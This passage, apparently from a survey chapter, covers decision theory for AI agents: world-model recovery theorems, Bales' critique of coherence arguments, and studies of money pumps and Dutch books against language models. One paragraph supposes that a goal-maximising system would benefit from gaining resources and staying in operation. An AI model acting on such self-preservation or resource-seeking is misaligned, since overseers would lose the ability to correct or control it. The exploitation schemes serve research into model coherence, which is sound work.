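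The choice between "at most k" and "more than k" is a bet of this kind, so Nayebi can estimate transition probabilities from how often the agent picks each side for each k. With m attempts and an average regret of 3%, taking g = 0.3 limits the average error to about 2/√m + 0.04, which is 0.06 for 10,000 attempts.

This limit stays above the average regret for every value of g, so it does not shrink to zero as the goals get longer, whereas the limit for a fixed failure rate does. A better analysis could not change this, because an agent with an average regret of 3% may be completely wrong about 3% of the transitions and exactly right about the rest. A small average error can therefore include the one mistake that matters, as it did for the owner who overrated one setting in 1,000.

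### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it cannot see the true state. Cifuentes extends the result to such agents, provided the goals are defined in terms of true states. The extension is odd because an agent can then achieve a goal without noticing. After the opening step it can act at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually make all the required attempts. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. It does fail if the goals are defined only in terms of what the agent observes. For example, an agent that always observes the same thing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

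Nayebi instead asks what the agent must be able to predict about its own future observations. Each bet specifies a series of actions and an event that may follow, such as "after three fast steps, the warning light is on". By the same argument, an agent with low average regret rarely takes the wrong side when the odds are clear.

Bets for or against an event don't reveal its exact probability, since a perfect agent bets the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. Nayebi instead lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. The chance at which the agent switches reveals the probability, much as the traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a gamble revealed Bangkok's utility. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten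 lotteries and an average regret of 1%, this bound is 0.0225, so the typical error is at most 0.15.

Low regret also requires memory. Suppose two machines look identical, but one has just been serviced and the other is overdue for service. The next fast step will break the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. An operator that forgets which is which has to bet the same way on both, so its average regret over the pair is 37.5% however it bets. An operator that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

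Two agents with almost no regret on the same bets must therefore remember the same distinctions, if neither stores more than it needs. Nayebi also considers agents in changing conditions, where the right side of a bet can flip. Their memory must track the current conditions, a role Nayebi compares to that of emotions. The theorem itself concerns only which histories an agent must tell apart.

### How much the recovered model is worth

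A model can be accurate enough for the theorem and still too coarse for planning. If fast steps never break the machine, a perfect operator picks "no breakdowns in 50 fast steps". The operator makes the same choice if each fast step has a 1% chance of breaking the machine, because the chance of no breakdowns is still 61%. The method of Richens and colleagues therefore estimates p as 0 in both cases. But if nobody can repair the machine and it earns 1 per step, then at γ = 0.99 the machine is worth 100 in the first case and about 50 in the second. Testing other goals of the same depth might distinguish the two cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

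Combining the theorem with the safe horizon shows how large this gap is. With a tolerance of 1, an agent can safely plan with H = 101 if its model error is at most 0.0001. Suppose each action has two possible results and the agent's failure rate is 0.5. The theorem then guarantees this accuracy for every transition only if the agent can handle goals of depth 100 million. A perfect agent would need a depth of about 20,000, because it always switches within one breakdown of the mean.

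The recovered model may also play no part in how the agent decides. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could extract the transition probabilities from it, although it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free" route to general agents means that such an agent must acquire the information in the model however it is trained, though it could still act by habit.

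The recovered model also doesn't have to match what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues measure success in the real environment, so they recover approximately true probabilities. They point out that if we measured success by the agent's own model, the same questions would recover that model, right or wrong. An agent that was consistently wrong about the machine would then pass the test. The utility theorems, by contrast, let us attribute to an agent beliefs and utilities that fit its choices, however mistaken the beliefs are.

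Even exact knowledge of every transition probability leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered. If a machine breaks on 10% of fast steps and 10% of slow steps, those rates don't determine whether a machine that broke on a fast step would have survived a slow one. Nayebi proves that no amount of success on these bets reveals such facts in general.

The theorems also require unusual abilities. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small part of the full set of goals, but testing every k from 0 to 50 for each of the 2,000 possible transitions in their test environment would still take 102,000 goals. Few designers would train an agent to return to the same state 50 times and get a particular number of failures. The goals also have no deadline, so an agent that discounts the future with an effective horizon of 10 has little reason to learn them well. Nayebi stresses that an agent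 need only learn the distinctions that its tasks test. The owner who always runs his machine slowly has been tested only on whether p is above 0.074.

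## Will capable AI systems be unexploitable expected utility maximisers?

A well-known argument about advanced AI concludes that any sufficiently capable system will behave as an expected utility maximiser, because otherwise others could take advantage of it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro outlined the idea in 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

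1. If an agent violates any of the expected utility axioms, some series of trades will lead it into a sure loss.
2. No series of trades will lead a capable AI system into a sure loss.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximised expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps us predict what they will do.

Bales includes the last step because the conclusion would be pointless without it. He rejects all three premises as stated, though he thinks weaker versions may be defensible. He also notes that Yudkowsky's view is more nuanced than this summary.

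### Avoiding loss without obeying the axioms

The first premise fails for continuity, because the closest thing to a money pump only makes an agent that violates continuity pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. Bales gives the example of a capable system whose designers want it to reduce suffering, and which counts each additional sufferer as equally bad. It may then treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay as much to remove a 0.1% chance of it as to remove a 10% chance.

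Such a system is not necessarily easy to cheat. An opponent might ask it for £100 and promise an infinitely good result in return. But the system would have to allow for the chance that the opponent is lying, and check whether another use of the £100 gives it a better chance of an infinitely good result. Bales thinks it would probably find a better use.

One could also drop continuity from the argument. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms can still be described mathematically, roughly by a list of utility functions in order of priority, where each only breaks ties left by those before it. Bales worries that such a loose description would predict little. He suggests it may be better to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and stop claiming that the threat of exploitation supports it.

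Completeness is in doubt too. As Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent that cannot rank all its options can avoid a sure loss by remembering what it has turned down. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works when the aim is to predict behaviour, but he does not defend this view in detail. Agents that stick to a plan can avoid a sure loss even if they violate independence or have cyclic preferences. A system can therefore avoid sure losses by changing how it plans instead of what it prefers, and may still violate the axioms.

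### How much is immunity worth?

The case for expecting immunity is that developers put great effort into making AI systems competent, and being exploitable makes a system less competent. Less capable systems lose customers and funding, and developers increasingly use AI to improve AI. Bales accepts that this pressure makes systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be. He doubts that it removes every weakness, because some successful institutions have kept theirs. Consider a company board that decides by majority vote:

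| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences form a cycle. Many boards still vote by majority, even though their companies face fierce competition. Presumably few people manage to exploit the cycles, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

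Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A mind that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent. He presents this point and the one about boards only as suggestive.

An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control something the agent wants. The dean could take $60 from the job candidate with cyclic preferences. But if only one employer in a thousand would try such a scheme, the candidate would lose an average of 6 cents per application, so protecting herself would not be worth much effort. Exploiters can also lie, make threats or use better knowledge of the stock market, which all work on a perfect expected utility maximiser too.

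Full protection also has drawbacks. Making a system better at finance might save it more money than putting the same effort into making its preferences consistent. Exact expected utility maximisation can take too much computing time. A system with cyclic preferences also faces a problem if it designs its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to leave out one of these preferences. If it leaves out the last and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to replace C with A, which its designer considers worse than C.

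AI systems differ from company boards in ways that could make exploitation more common. Bales mentions that an opponent might obtain a system's source code. Many copies of the same model can also run at once, so a scheme that works on one copy may work on thousands. Losses can also occur without an opponent, if offers happen to arise in an unlucky order in the ordinary course of events. These are good reasons to remove the weaknesses that are likely to cause losses, but they do not justify the effort of removing every weakness.

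### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. It seems to have cyclic preferences, but Bales points out that we can also describe it as wanting a banana at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. On that description, it got what it wanted for three pence. In general, if we give a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, every possible agent maximises expected utility. We therefore learn nothing from being told that an AI system does so.

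The usual reply is to restrict the utility function. If the agent cares only about which fruit it has at the end and how much money it has left, no utility function that values money can explain why it paid three pence to get its apple back. We can then predict that an expected utility maximiser would not do this.

The money pumps also need some restriction of this kind. An agent that wanted to hold the three fruits in that order has lost nothing, so it has not been exploited. Calling the three pence a loss assumes that the agent does not care about the order. The objection therefore shows that the argument depends on an assumption about what AI systems will care about, though it does not make the argument empty.

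More specific assumptions yield more interesting predictions. Bales gives the example of a system that gains 1 unit of utility for each game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Whatever its strategy, it would probably benefit from gaining resources and staying in operation. But this prediction requires knowing that training will produce goals with so few limits. Researchers might learn this by studying current training methods, or argue that successful systems tend to have simple goals. They would also have to assume limits on the system's probabilities, since strange enough beliefs can explain almost any behaviour. Bales wonders whether knowing a system's goals would then be more useful than knowing that it maximises expected utility. He recommends using several kinds of model side by side.

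### Does "approximately" rescue the argument?

Bales considers several weaker conclusions. Capable systems might come as close to maximising expected utility as their computing power allows. They might do so only in situations they are likely to meet, or only where someone is likely to exploit them. Citing Yudkowsky, he suggests that they might look like expected utility maximisers in most of their dealings with humans, because they would avoid the kinds of exploitation that humans can carry out. The weakest conclusion is that the threat of exploitation pushes systems towards maximising expected utility, though perhaps not very far.

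The theorem of Chambers and Echenique partly supports this, because it shows that an agent that almost satisfies independence has utilities close to those of an expected utility maximiser. But the theorem assumes exact transitivity, and its ε must bound the largest violation over all mixtures, whereas training mostly reduces violations in the situations it includes. Suppose a system chooses consistently in 999 out of 1,000 kinds of offer. If offers arrive at random, it will rarely lose anything, but an exploiter who knows which kind it handles inconsistently will always make that kind of offer.

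Selecting for competence can also push a system away from the axioms. In Camara's example with 100 decisions, the greedy rule broke the axioms and achieved five times as much as the consistent agent, so a developer who cared about results would choose the greedy rule. The assumption that a capable system approximately maximises expected utility is therefore a reasonable guide to how it behaves in familiar situations, but not to how it will respond to offers an opponent has designed to exploit it.

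### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how consistent the preferences of language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers. The function gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

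Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. The largest had cyclic preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that tosses a coin for each pair. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

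*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four groups of outcomes. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also found that preferences estimated from models' choices between uncertain prospects described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

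Choices that closely fit a utility function at one time can still be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and larger models tended to fit such curves better. Suppose an agent discounts a payment due in t months by the factor 1/(1 + 0.1t), and applies the same rule afresh each month. It is due to receive $1,000 in 24 months. An exploiter offers to exchange this for $1,050 in 25 months, for a $5 fee. The agent accepts because it values the later payment at $300 today and the original at $294. After 24 months, it values the $1,050, still a month away, at only $955, so it pays the exploiter another $40 to switch back to $1,000 immediately. The agent receives the original payment on the original date, but has lost $45 in fees. The scheme works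 if the agent does not foresee the second offer. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether any model would make both swaps.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that the original test was too easy. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote six variations on each, three less desirable and three more desirable. They then asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, it should also prefer the improved version to B. It should therefore choose each version over B at least as often as it chooses any less desirable version over B. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

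| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and the next version 9 times. But seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts, so even the lowest score is far from random. All three models did better when allowed to reason before answering, though the largest did worse than the middle one. Three models from one family cannot overturn a trend across 23 models, but Andrews considers the strength of that trend contested. The two results are also compatible, because three outcomes picked at random from 500 are often far apart in value and easy to rank, while small variations on one outcome are closer in value and harder to rank.

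Other studies give a mixed picture. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten Llama models generally satisfied transitivity, and that the only violations came from versions trained for chat. According to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested all four axioms and found widespread violations, but far better compliance from models that reasoned at greater length. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much someone would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, but the models were judging other people's preferences, not making their own choices.

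### One ranking or several?

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that this alone is not irrational, since a consistent agent can vary its choices too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether random error around a fixed utility could explain models' choices, and rejected that explanation. The models' preferences still violated transitivity when the prompt wording and option order stayed the same.

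If a model instead switches between several rankings, each ranking may be consistent. Suppose it uses Alice's, Bob's and Carol's rankings equally often. Over many conversations, it will choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. A researcher who recorded the majority choice for each pair would find a cycle.

Whether an exploiter could profit depends on when the model switches rankings. If it picks a new ranking for every offer, he can repeat each offer until it accepts. Each swap takes 1.5 offers on average, so he can complete the cycle in about 4.5 offers and collect three fees. If it keeps the same ranking throughout a conversation, it will always refuse one of the three swaps, so he can't complete the cycle. The model's answers to isolated questions look the same in both cases.

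### The effect of how options are presented

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, given the expected return and standard deviation of each. Every question came in a new session, and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could read the exact probability of each answer from the model's internal scores. For the other five, they mostly estimated it from repeated answers.

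All 12 models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. When two comparisons implied a third, four models, including GPT-4o, respected it in every case, seven did so in at least 95.7% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%.

These figures average over both orders of the options, which cancels out the effect of any preference for a particular position. To measure that preference, Buchanan and Foster offered the models two identical portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to treating them equally, with a result equivalent to choosing one letter 58% of the time. Several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose the same letter almost every time.

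Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the choice between the original two. Gemma 4 had the lowest score on this test, equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, which is enough to turn an even choice into 94% to 6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent change in the odds was only about 17%.

Buchanan and Foster argue that the preference for a position does no economic harm when the portfolios are identical, since the model gets the same thing either way. They also say the preference appears among nearly identical options, where it could be costly. Suppose an option's position outweighs a difference of 0.1 percentage points in expected return. An exploiter could repeatedly offer a portfolio that earns 0.1 points less than the current one, always placing it in the position the model prefers. After 50 swaps, the model would have given up 5 points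 of return, although each choice was almost a tie. The study did not include such a series of offers, and a model that could see the earlier swaps might refuse.

The researchers also estimated each model's attitude to risk by fitting the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. All the models disliked risk, but β ranged from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. By this formula, the Qwen models would choose a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% over a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, while Ministral 3 would choose the safer portfolio. The researchers could also train Llama 3.1 8B to have a value of β that they had picked in advance. Developers can therefore change at least this preference directly, without waiting for competition to do it.

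### Dutch books against stated probabilities

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 sets of related questions about future events. Ten sets covered an event and its opposite, ten covered a series of increasingly demanding thresholds, and ten described the same event in different words. The table gives some of Gemini's answers when each question came in a separate chat. The last column shows the sure profit from a bet of 1 on each question.

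| First question | Second question | Probabilities | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | Someone who is not a Democrat wins | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | Russia controls at least 75% | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027 | The death toll reaches four figures | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.07 |

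When the models answered the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and question type. When they answered a whole set in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and one set in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but keep no record of their opinions between chats. The researchers counted every discrepancy, however small, and used settings that let answers vary at random, so some of the disagreement between chats may be due to chance.

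They also tested how the models update their probabilities. In one task, a model was given all the relevant probabilities and had to identify an invented protein from the results of experiments. In a small example with four proteins, the correct probability for the leading candidate after one experiment was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first. In the full experiments, the models that answered immediately ended up giving the right protein a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's, while Gemma matched the ideal Bayesian when it could reason first.

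On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini reasoned correctly about the method but made up the simulation's results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.85 when the correct figure was 0.26, but gave 0.27 once it could run code. More computation made the models more coherent here, much as reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' preferences more consistent. Neither improvement depended on pressure from exploiters.

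*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the size of the sure profit an opponent could make, instead of counting the cases where one was possible. The researchers showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall within each of various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. An opponent who bets a third of a unit on each of the three questions gains 0.011 units whatever the return.

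Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average sure profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Extra information did not always help. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when it saw the company's name and a news headline, and irrelevant details could increase the sure profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on these forecasts, so the profits measure incoherence rather than real losses.

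### From inconsistent answers to actual losses

None of these experiments gave a model something of value and then tried to win it back through trades. The researchers calculated what an opponent could win if the model made the trades its answers implied it would accept. The closest to real trading is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), in which models chose whether to take on contracts that could make a profit or a loss. The paper fitted a utility function to each model's choices and found that all the models were risk-averse, though most were less so after larger losses. But the contracts were not a money pump. According to Andrews, a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructs both Dutch books and money pumps against language models, but his summary does not indicate whether any model carried out the trades.

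To test directly whether a model can be exploited, researchers could give it an asset and some money, make it a series of offers, and compare what it ends up with to what it would have had by refusing them all. They would need to make the same offers both within one conversation and across separate ones. They would also need to vary whether the model is told which offers are coming, since the money pumps that work on short-sighted agents differ from those that work on agents with foresight.

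Separate conversations may be the greater danger for a business that uses a language model to quote prices. An opponent could sell one copy of Gemini a bet on a Democratic win for 0.50 and another copy a bet against it for 0.55. Neither copy would detect a problem, but the business would pay 1.05 for bets that together return exactly 1. Even a perfect predictor of text can give different prices for the same bet when the wording changes, as in the earlier example of formal and casual questions. The business could protect itself by checking each new quote against a shared record of all its prices, even if the model remained incoherent.

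Andrews recommends testing a model in one fixed role at a time, because it is unclear whether a model's answers should agree across roles. This makes sense for judging whether the model is rational, but an opponent who can trade with all the roles at once has no reason to treat them separately. Whether isolated inconsistencies lead to losses therefore depends partly on who bears the combined result of those trades, as well as on how the model chooses.
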